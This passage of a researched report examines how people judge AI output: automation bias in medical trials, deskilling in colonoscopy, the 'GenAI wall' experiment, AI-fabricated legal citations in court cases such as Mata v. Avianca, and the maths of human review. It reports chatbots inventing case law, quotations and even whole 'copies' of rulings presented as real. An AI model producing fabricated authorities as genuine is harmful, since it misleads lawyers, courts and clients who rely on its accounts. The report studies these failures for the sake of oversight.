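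Both trials compared doctors who received different help. Neither compared doctors with different expertise, so we don't know how a cardiologist and a dermatologist would each respond to the same fluent but wrong answer about the heart. That is the open question that matters most for people who judge chatbot answers outside their field.

### A chatbot in the waiting room

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of real consultations at two hospitals in western China. The 2,069 participants were mostly patients, and the rest were caregivers. Two groups talked to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist, one with help from staff, and a third group did not use it. PreA asked about the patient's history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report. The 111 specialists read these reports just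 before seeing each patient.

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA without help from staff, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. To check whether doctors were copying the chatbot, Tao and colleagues tested whether an automatic classifier could distinguish notes written after a PreA report from notes written without one. It did little better than chance, with a score of 0.57 that was not statistically significant. They also found no significant difference in any of the five parts of the notes, including diagnosis and treatment. They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

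It is good evidence that the specialists did not paste in the chatbot's text wholesale, but weaker evidence that the chatbot did not influence them. PreA's diagnosis matched the doctor's in two thirds of the cases that Tao and colleagues compared, and in most of the others the doctor had left that part of the notes blank. When both wrote "asthma", nobody can tell from the notes whether the doctor got the diagnosis from the chatbot or would have written it anyway. Also, 72 of the 111 specialists said PreA was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features, so some of them evidently thought it had affected their judgement.

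The trial also included no planted errors, so it can't show how the specialists would have responded to a wrong report. And they were reading about patients in their own disciplines, where they are probably best at resisting bad advice. The result is reassuring about specialists using a reasonably good chatbot, but it doesn't contradict the experiments in which non-specialists followed wrong advice.

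The much larger Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, measured results for patients. In it, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or in the standard way by two readers. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI. Some radiologists may well have followed wrong advice from the AI, but any harm was smaller than the benefit of finding more cancers.

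### Why planted errors may exaggerate the harm

The most obvious reason is that experimenters make the advice wrong far more often than most hospitals would tolerate. The share of wrong advice was a quarter in Gaube and colleagues' first experiment, 30% in the main part of the mammography study, and about half for both the residents and the doctors who received ChatGPT's planted errors. A lower share would reduce the average harm. If Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists were always as accurate with right suggestions, and with wrong ones, as they were in the study, their overall accuracy would vary like this:

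| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Inexperienced radiologists | Very experienced radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% | 71% |
| 5% | 77% | 80% |

Most of the difference in overall accuracy between the groups disappears when the system is usually right, though the errors would still matter to the patients affected. In 1,000 mammograms with 50 wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists would get about 10 of those 50 right and very experienced ones about 23.

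But systems in clinical use are not always so reliable. Sánchez also describes a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers did, they found it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

Comparing right advice with wrong advice can also make the harm look larger than it is, because part of the gap is the benefit of the right advice. The general practitioners gained 13 points from good output on everyday cases and lost 24 from bad output. Without their unaided answers, researchers might have reported only the 37-point gap and attributed all of it to automation bias.

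Experimenters also choose errors that people are likely to believe. Gaube and colleagues had six radiologists confirm that the wrong diagnoses were plausible, and supported each with invented findings. A real system's mistakes may be less plausible. The study was online, and the doctors had no patient to examine. They were told the eight cases would take 10 to 15 minutes, and the only reward was a raffle. In a hospital they could have ordered another scan or asked a colleague.

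### Why they may understate it

The calculation above assumes that readers would catch the same share of errors if errors were rare. Lyell and Coiera's findings on consistently accurate aids suggest they might catch fewer. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions to build trust, but a radiologist at work might see hundreds in a row and may have stopped looking for mistakes by the time one appears.

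Disease is also much more common in experiments than in screening. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of cancer and healthy cases to study how this mix affects radiologists. In the MASAI trial, screening found cancer in only about one woman in 200. A reader who expects cancer in half the images has more reason to look for cancers the AI missed.

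Readers often fail to catch such misses. In a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, the median reader working alone found 71% of the cancers in a set of cases, but only 39% when using an AI that had missed them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also spent less time looking at the cancers in these cases. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the readers were specialists doing their usual work. A non-specialist would have even less reason to search an image in which the AI had found no cancer.

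These measures don't capture some harms. In an earlier pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe, an AI estimate that matched an expert's own mistake reinforced it. A count of correct answers that turned wrong would leave this out, since the expert's answer was already wrong. Short experiments also can't detect a gradual loss of skill, which one study of colonoscopy suggests may follow routine use of AI.

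Time may be the largest difference between an experiment and a clinic. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied more on the AI when they had to hurry. The specialists in the Chinese trial, who had a waiting room full of patients, spent an average of 15 seconds reading each chatbot report.

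## What happens to professional work that relies on AI output

A doctor who has only seconds to read a chatbot's report must take most of it on trust. If a whole profession works this way, outsiders may take over some of its work and more errors may enter its records. Its members may also lose skills, and a few senior people may be left to check everything. Nobody can run a ten-year controlled trial on a whole profession, so most of the evidence comes from small experiments, before-and-after comparisons and lists of incidents.

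### Outsiders who take on specialist work

Many companies hope that AI will let employees do work that used to need a specialist. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested this at a British firm with people from three occupations. According to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), the firm was IG Group, a financial technology company, and 78 of its employees took part. Some regularly wrote articles for its website. Others were marketing specialists who understood roughly what the writers did but had never written such an article. The rest were software developers and data scientists with no background in marketing or writing.

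Every participant had to plan and then write an article. The researchers chose at random who could use AI, and IG executives scored the results from 1 to 5.

| | Plan, without AI | Plan, with AI | Article, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Developers and data scientists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

In planning, AI closed the gap between the groups, and the outsiders who used it did better than the writers who didn't. In writing, it brought the marketing specialists almost level with the writers but didn't improve the technologists' scores, which were 3.42 without it and 3.38 with it. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI stops closing the gap the "GenAI wall".

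*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), co-written by Iavor Bojinov, who also co-wrote the study, uses interviews with the participants to explain the difference. The technologists wrote as if for a technical manual. They cut articles below the length that works best for search engines, and deleted lines that invited the reader to act because they saw no use for them. One data scientist who hadn't fully understood the AI's suggestions said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Harvard Business Review reports that many technologists pasted the AI's text into their articles. Some therefore rejected good suggestions while others accepted whatever they got, and neither group could tell how good the draft was.

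A comparison with unedited AI drafts would make the result easier to interpret. If an unedited draft scored 3.9, the technologists made it worse, and IG would do better to stop them from editing. If it scored 3.4, the writers and marketing specialists improved it, and IG needs them.

The experiment was also small. Its 78 participants came from three occupations and worked with or without AI, so each group had only about 13 people. Similar scores in groups that small don't establish that the groups were equally good. The executives were judging whether an article suited the company's website, and an outsider with AI might match a specialist's style but still get a fact wrong. Even so, the pattern fits Ballantyne and Dunning's view that skills carry over less well to distant fields.

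In the best-known earlier experiment, from 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a series of business tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants who used it worked faster and produced better work. On a task the researchers had designed to be beyond the model, those who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. The researchers called the uneven boundary between these two kinds of task the "jagged technological frontier".

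GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might well solve the task it failed, so the experiment is no longer a guide to which tasks are safe. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall at IG to move too, and advise companies to keep reassessing where it is. Reassessing it requires someone who can recognise a bad result, and a company that has replaced its writers with developers may no longer employ anyone who can.

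### Counting false citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and a language model can easily cite one that doesn't exist. Judges who notice often say so in public rulings, so AI errors are better documented in law than in any other profession. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects rulings from around the world in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI invented. It also includes a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

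On 10 October 2026 his database contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026.

These counts don't measure how often lawyers file false citations, because nobody knows how many filings are written with AI. They also include only the false citations that a judge noticed and wrote about. As UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts it, "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught". Even the published cases are hard to count. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had attached warnings to 889 and 797.

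The rise in cases from 2023 to 2026 doesn't prove that lawyers became more careless, because more of them were using AI and more judges had learned to look for its mistakes. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide then fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may be checking more, or models may be producing fewer fabrications, but courts may also have stopped remarking on fabrications because they are no longer surprised by them.

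The lack of a denominator also makes it hard to compare products, since a tool can be rare in the database simply because few people use it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) says that Charlotin's data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots. But Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers named a tool. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and some 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

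Researchers can measure how often a model invents citations by giving it a fixed set of tasks. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not last, and GPT-5.1 had an error rate of 6.57%. If every citation carries that risk independently, the chance that a document with n citations contains at least one false one is

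1 − (1 − 0.0657)ⁿ

If errors were independent, 49% of documents with ten citations would contain at least one false citation, as would 74% of those with twenty. The true shares would be lower because false citations probably cluster in documents on obscure points, and OpenAI has since released newer models. Even so, a low error rate per citation doesn't make it safe to file a document without reading it.

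### From a draft to a fine

The Straits Times describes a Louisiana personal injury case in which a lawyer used the chatbot Claude to write a motion to exclude evidence. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version with the court without reviewing it.

Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven quotations that either did not appear in the rulings cited or misrepresented them. On 18 May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course about using AI in legal practice. He also granted part of the motion.

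The clerk's check gave the lawyer evidence that Claude was unreliable on this document. Most people who trust a chatbot never get such evidence, yet he responded by asking Claude to fix the document. Part of the motion succeeded anyway, so a reader who asked only whether its argument sounded reasonable might have found nothing wrong.

Other lawyers have also kept filing fake citations after a warning. In the New York case LeTennier, a lawyer's appeal papers contained 23 fake citations, many of which he filed after learning of the problem. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, he told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court fined him $5,000 for the false ones.

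In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made AI-invented citations a widely known problem, two lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 because he found they had acted in bad faith after the citations were questioned.

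One of the invented decisions then briefly entered the legal record. Castel attached the text of "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" to his ruling as an example, with a do-not-cite watermark. UNC Law Library recounts that both Westlaw and Lexis imported the text and added links from it to other fake cases. Within a few days, the companies replaced the text with an image that had no searchable text or links.

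The correction seems to have held. By June 2026 other courts had cited the *Mata* ruling more than 260 times, but only one had cited Varghese, in a ruling about the danger of invented cases. Both companies now put a notice on rulings that discuss invented citations. They can add it only when a judge has identified the citation as false, so a fake citation that the judge misses gets no notice.

### When the court makes the mistake

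In 2025 two federal judges had to withdraw or replace their own orders. According to Bloomberg Law, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting order quoted passages that didn't exist. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi said his law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes in education. Between them, the orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

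Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that neither order had gone through the judge's usual review. In a letter quoted in Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025), Wingate explained that every draft normally went through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that his chambers had published an early draft by mistake. He called this "a lapse in human oversight".

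In October 2026 the federal appeals court for the region overturned a later injunction that Wingate had issued in the case and ordered that another judge take over. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), Wingate had maintained that the errors were clerical and did not affect his core reasoning. According to The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the appeals court disagreed because he had removed the invented facts from his order without explaining why it should stand without them. The court also found serious legal errors that better citation checking would not have fixed.

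An Oregon court made a similar objection in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, which Vaquill lists as the most expensive American case involving a lawyer, at $110,204.38. The court held that deleting fake cases but keeping the statements of law they had supported was not a correction. Someone who reaches a conclusion from false evidence may still believe it after the evidence is removed, in which case a list of corrected citations can hide the larger error.

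### Consulting, research and medicine

Unlike court filings, consultants' reports have no opposing lawyer whose job is to attack them. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of the fee for a report on the welfare system. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who knew the field, had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version that disclosed its use of AI, and the government said the recommendations had not changed. Conclusions can hold up despite false references, as the partly successful motion in Louisiana shows, but it remains unclear what purpose the false references served in the report.

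In research, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) used changes in vocabulary to estimate how much of the text in peer reviews at several AI conferences a language model had written or substantially altered. They concluded that it was a noticeable minority. Their estimate covers all the reviews at those conferences, so it gives a proportion, which the court cases do not. But it doesn't measure the reviewers' judgment. A reviewer who studied a paper closely and had a chatbot polish his English could leave the same traces in the wording as one who never read the paper.

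Medicine has only begun to collect such incidents. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. These first few claims show that the problem exists, but not whether patients are worse off than they were without AI.

### Lack of knowledge and lack of checking

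False citations come from lawyers as well as from people without legal training. In Vaquill's count, people representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries, or 59%, and lawyers for 587.

People without a lawyer may not know that chatbots invent cases, or how to tell whether a real case supports their argument. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), says it is no wonder that they depend on free or cheap AI tools when most people in the United States can't afford legal representation. These litigants may also have no way to check a case, because many American rulings are available only through paid services, as Liu and colleagues point out. Canada has a free database of most court opinions, so its courts can reasonably expect anyone to check that a case exists.

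Most of the lawyers knew how to check and had the means to do it. The lawyer in Louisiana didn't need more legal training to read his own motion. As Charlotin told the news agency AFP, no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to be sure that one exists is to look it up. An assistant without a law degree could do that almost as well as a distinguished professor. Lack of expertise therefore can't explain why lawyers file invented cases, and more expertise wouldn't necessarily stop them.

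Other errors do require knowledge to detect. Liu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of false citation:

- The case does not exist.
- The citation leads to a different case from the one named.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quotation is not exact.
- The case is real but does not support the point for which the lawyer cites it.

Anyone with access to a good database can catch the first two, but somebody has to read and understand the ruling to catch the last. Charlotin's entry for *Mata*, the most famous case of invented rulings, lists seven misrepresentations of case law besides ten fabrications. If lawyers start looking up every citation, misrepresentations will probably make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

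An employer who mistakes a lack of expertise for a lack of care, or the reverse, will choose the wrong remedy. Telling the engineer to take more care over lisinopril won't teach him medicine, and hiring a cardiologist won't help much if she approves the answer without reading it. Employers can also cause the haste themselves. The Straits Times reports that time pressure makes the problem in the courts worse, and a firm that allows ten minutes to check a long brief is in effect choosing to leave it unchecked.

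### Skills that go unused

A professional who checks carefully may get worse at it if a machine does the work she used to practise on. The most direct evidence of this deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Hospitals use it to judge quality because doctors can't remove adenomas they miss.

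Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, looked at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible adenomas on the screen. They considered only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors were all experienced.

| Examinations without AI | Number | Adenomas found in | Detection rate |
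|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients examined afterwards. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured.

Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, however, so something else may have changed. If doctors tended to use AI, once it was available, for patients they expected to have adenomas, the patients left for ordinary examinations would have fewer adenomas, and the detection rate would fall even without any loss of skill. Sánchez names changes in the mix of patients as a possible explanation, along with seasonal variation and longer trends.

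Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to seeing a box around each suspicious spot may look less actively when the AI is unavailable. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Three months of data can't show which of these happened. Sánchez searched the literature in July and August 2026 and found no other study that measured the effect directly, so a frequently repeated claim about AI and doctors' skills is based on 19 people in one country.

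The evidence for the same technology's benefits is stronger. AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial with 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another with 1,058. The gain in the first trial was mostly in small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed or died of cancer.

If these gains and the Polish decline are all real and apply to the same doctors, a hospital can estimate whether it comes out ahead. Let s be the share of examinations done with AI and g the gain in percentage points when doctors use it. The average change in the detection rate is then

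gs − 6(1 − s)

With the 14.4-point gain from the first trial, the hospital finds adenomas in more patients than before once it uses AI in more than 29% of examinations. With the 8.8-point gain from the second, the threshold is 41%. A hospital that uses AI for nearly everybody would therefore come out ahead on detection even if its doctors got worse at working alone. The harm would fall on the minority examined without AI, for instance when the system is out of order.

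The doctors in Poland had learned their skills before the AI arrived, but beginners who start with AI may never acquire them. Olga Pirog, who used to lead data and AI at IG, told Harvard Business Review that companies that hire only experts to edit AI output "destroy the pipeline for cultivating future experts". She also thinks beginners should spend less of their training grinding through drafts and more of it learning what makes writing good. It is uncertain whether people can learn to judge work they have never done. The experiment at IG measured how well the marketing specialists wrote with AI, not whether they could later write without it. Asking them wouldn't settle that, because people are poor judges of their own ability.

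### Fewer people to do more checking

AI can speed up writing much more than checking. Suppose a senior lawyer reviews the work of four juniors, who each write two briefs a week with ten citations per brief. Checking a citation takes her three minutes, so she spends four hours a week checking them. With AI, each junior writes four briefs a week with 15 citations per brief, and her checking takes 12 hours. A model that produced half as many false citations would not reduce this time, because she would still have to check all 240 citations to find the false ones.

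These numbers are invented, but Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document. The models also draw on less familiar cases, which can take longer to verify. So checking can take more work even as the error rate falls.

Direct measurements of this burden are scarce, and the clearest comes from software. Xu and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects after Copilot, an AI programming assistant, was introduced. Less experienced contributors produced more code, and the experienced developers who maintained the projects had more of it to review and wrote less of their own. The total amount of code still rose, so a company that measured only that would have missed the added burden on its experienced developers.

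In the courts, the extra work falls partly on people who never chose to use AI. Opposing lawyers, judges and clerks have to search for cases that don't exist. Liu and colleagues note that one federal court called this an "enormous waste of judicial resources". American federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, though nobody has measured how much of the courts' time goes on false citations. In Wingate's chambers, a second law clerk now has to review every draft independently before the judge sees it, and staff attach a printed copy of every case cited, which adds work even to orders that contain no mistakes.

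AI doesn't always create more work for senior staff. In the Swedish mammography trial, it gave radiologists less to read. Pirog says AI drafts freed IG's expert writers to refine articles and adjust their tone. In both cases, the AI supplied work that a specialist could judge quickly. Software maintainers have a harder job when a stranger sends them code that neither side has thought through.

Software could also do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from American appeal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them using legal databases and the web. It caught every nonexistent case and 97% of wrong case names, but only 18% of wrong page numbers, because free databases often omit the official page numbers. The human work that AI is replacing also contained mistakes. GPT-5 found more than ten typing errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs, all filed before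 2022.

These percentages measure how many errors GPT-5 caught. They leave out the sound citations it wrongly questioned, each of which someone has to check. GPT-5 also missed 16% of the misrepresentations, and finding those would still take a lawyer with time to read the cited cases.

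## Which safeguards work

A lawyer who reviews GPT-5's list of suspect citations will probably correct some of its mistakes, but she may also strike out a sound citation. A human check can make a good system's results worse if the reviewer adds more errors than she removes.

Suppose an AI is right with probability a, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share o of its right answers. After the review, the share of wrong answers is

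(1 − a)(1 − c) + a·o

The first term covers the errors the reviewer missed, and the second covers those he added. Beck and colleagues' crowd workers caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of values that broke the written definitions. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer spoils 5% of its right answers, correcting 82% of its errors lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.3%, but correcting only 31% raises it to 11.4%.

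The review reduces errors only if c is greater than a·o / (1 − a). For a reviewer who spoils 5% of right answers, this threshold rises steeply as the AI improves:

| AI's own error rate | Share of errors he must correct to help | Final error rate if he corrects 82% | Final error rate if he corrects 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | more than 20% | 7.6% | 17.8% |
| 10% | more than 45% | 6.3% | 11.4% |
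| 5% | more than 95% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| 2% | impossible | 5.3% | 6.3% |

When an AI gets only 2% of its answers wrong, a reviewer who corrects every error still does harm if he introduces errors into more than 2% of the answers.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its mathematical guarantees in similar terms. They depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out, and users of the method must supply both rates. An employer who has never measured how often his reviewers change correct answers to wrong ones can't tell whether the review helps.

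The calculation gives every error the same weight. A clinic might sensibly prefer querying twenty correct doses to missing one dangerous one, and so keep a reviewer who raises the overall error rate.

### Letting people say they don't know

A reviewer who leaves the AI's answer alone when in doubt will correct fewer errors, but he will also change fewer right answers to wrong ones. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 82% of its wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones raises the error rate to 5.7%. If leaving answers alone when in doubt lowers those two figures to 50% and 1%, the final error rate is 3.5%.

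These figures are invented, and the benefit depends on whether people doubt the answers they get wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people two-choice questions about medicine, two branches of law and Lojban, an invented language. Before getting any help, participants were right 55% of the time overall and 60% of the time when they said they were doing more than guessing. Letting them skip questions when they were guessing would have removed some wrong answers, but four in ten of the remaining answers would still have been wrong.

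Abstaining takes a rater little effort, but the employer must then find somebody else to judge the item. Employers therefore have a reason to discourage abstaining, as Google did with its Gemini raters, but raters who feel they must answer will supply guesses that look like judgements.

### Sending doubtful items elsewhere

An employer can also use an AI's confidence in its verdicts to decide which items a person should check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI searched the web and judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the same verdict. Crowd workers selected for general competence, not for skill at checking facts, judged the same sentences.

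The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was at most 62% confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority. Using the workers' verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The review calculation explains why this works. In a later round, individual workers contradicted about 29% of the AI's right verdicts on the doubtful sentences. When an AI is right 60.5% of the time, a reviewer who does that must correct more than 44% of its errors to improve on it, and these workers corrected about 62%. If they had contradicted right verdicts at the same rate across all 1,918 sentences, they could not have improved on the AI even by correcting every error.

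Routing doubtful cases to people can't catch the errors an AI makes confidently. Based on the published percentages, the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of them were among the 280 sent to reviewers. Reviewers never saw the other 125 or so errors, so even perfect reviewing would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

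Disagreement between models is another possible sign that an answer is wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended factual questions, a stronger model did better. Neither kind of model would help detect a mistake that all the models had learned from the same source, as may have happened with the disputed ampule question in Humanity's Last Exam.

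None of this tests what happens when the doubtful items go to specialists. Specialists would presumably correct more errors than crowd workers do and change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but they would cost more.

### Judging first, and seeing evidence instead of a verdict

The employer must decide what to show the person judging an item, and when. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to an answer before seeing it, which is consistent with Ziadeh and Knoche's review. However, the AI saves less time this way because the person must first judge every item in full without help.

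Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer doesn't protect people much if their own answer is only a guess. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers answered 48 hard questions. They recorded how likely each answer seemed, read GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, meaning that people gained confidence in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. An engineer who finds the dose of lisinopril on a website could easily become more confident in the rest of the AI's answer too.

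Hiding the AI's verdict may work better. Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of workers different parts of the AI's output on the doubtful sentences. Workers who saw its search results and quotations from the sources, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. When the AI was wrong, they did no worse than unaided workers (64.0% against 61.5%). Workers who also saw its reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, at 86%, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong.

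Workers who saw the AI's confidence alongside its verdict still relied on the AI too much, even though the confidence scores were fairly accurate. By contrast, using majority votes from workers who saw only the evidence raised accuracy on the whole set from 89.3% to 91.3%.

In a third round, the pool of workers had more practice, and those without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. Seeing the evidence no longer improved workers' accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and seeing the AI's full output reduced it. An employer would therefore have to keep testing a display even after it had worked.

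Labels can also confuse the people using them, as professional annotators found in a pilot for *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023). The researchers dropped the "Certain" and "Uncertain" labels before the main experiment, in which 78 annotators marked faces in videos so that software could blur them. An AI that suggested every possible face, including doubtful ones, helped annotators miss fewer faces and finish sooner than an AI that suggested only those it was confident about. Deleting a wrong box took two clicks, while adding a box for a missed face could mean adjusting it frame by frame.

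An AI that over-reports possible problems might similarly help raters find omissions in medical answers. But while anyone can see that a lamp is not a face, a rater needs medical knowledge to reject a false warning about kidneys. Raters without that knowledge would have to pass every warning to someone else.

A more specific kind of warning tells people where the system tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tried this with 225 people who classified reviews, satellite images or birds. Participants with an AI knew it was 90% accurate overall. Some also learned its accuracy on particular kinds of item it often got wrong. These notes could raise accuracy because people corrected the AI on those items and relied on it more for the others, although they did not report trusting it more. The notes helped less when the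 failure was already obvious, or when people knew the AI was wrong but couldn't work out the right answer.

A note saying "This chatbot often leaves out warnings about kidney function" would be useful to the engineer because he can look for the word "kidney". One saying "This chatbot is often wrong about drug interactions" would worry him without giving him anything specific to look for. But someone who knows medicine has to discover the pattern before anyone can write the useful note.

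### Training and incentives

Workers improved between rounds in Jain and colleagues' study, which suggests that practice makes people better at checking facts, although the better workers may also have been more likely to return. Searching for a source is a general skill, so the result doesn't show that practice would teach anyone pharmacology.

Coaching has a weaker record. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants tips that had seemed to help people in earlier research, such as asking the model for specific facts before asking for its answer. The participants still did worse than the model. In the second study, half of the freelancers also got a list of AI-written questions to research, but they were no more accurate than the rest. Specialists judged only about 40% of the questions likely to help.

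Money did not make up for missing knowledge either. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect in the first study. In the second, a later group could earn $15 for each correct answer and was 74–75% accurate, compared with 72–74% for the earlier group. Bonuses had also not helped Beck and colleagues' crowd workers, and making pilots accountable had not reduced their errors with automation. Incentives should work better on lawyers who file citations without looking them up, because they know how to check.

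### Putting specialists' knowledge into rubrics

Specialists can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that other people or a model then apply, instead of judging every answer themselves. OpenAI's HealthBench scores chatbots' answers about health against criteria written by physicians. A cardiologist might require an answer about lisinopril to mention a lower dose for patients with poor kidney function. An engineer can check for that in seconds and reuse the criterion for every model that answers the question.

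Each criterion in a rubric has to describe something a non-specialist can see. He would need specialist knowledge to apply "The dose is appropriate for the patient". Giving him a definition may not be enough, since most of Beck and colleagues' workers misapplied one that was on their screens. A rubric also leaves out anything its author did not think of, and a mistake in it will affect every answer.

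In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024, presented at the CHI conference in 2026), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues compared the criteria that specialists, non-specialists and language models write for judging AI answers. They interviewed five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services. Everyone wrote criteria for three prompts, first from the prompt alone and again after reading three AI answers. Five language models did the same.

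The specialists' criteria were the most exact. One dietitian wanted recommended breakfast cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. Lay users asked for plain language, clear layout and affordable food. The models' criteria mostly restated the prompt. For example, one was that the response should offer "clear, actionable dietary advice".

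The most telling difference was that, before seeing any answers, dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria that required asking the patient for information missing from the prompt, while the lay users and the models wrote none. A question about the patient's kidneys is one example. But dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the answer was understandable until they saw the answers, when they wrote an average of 4.2. Some lay users had considered this before seeing any answers.

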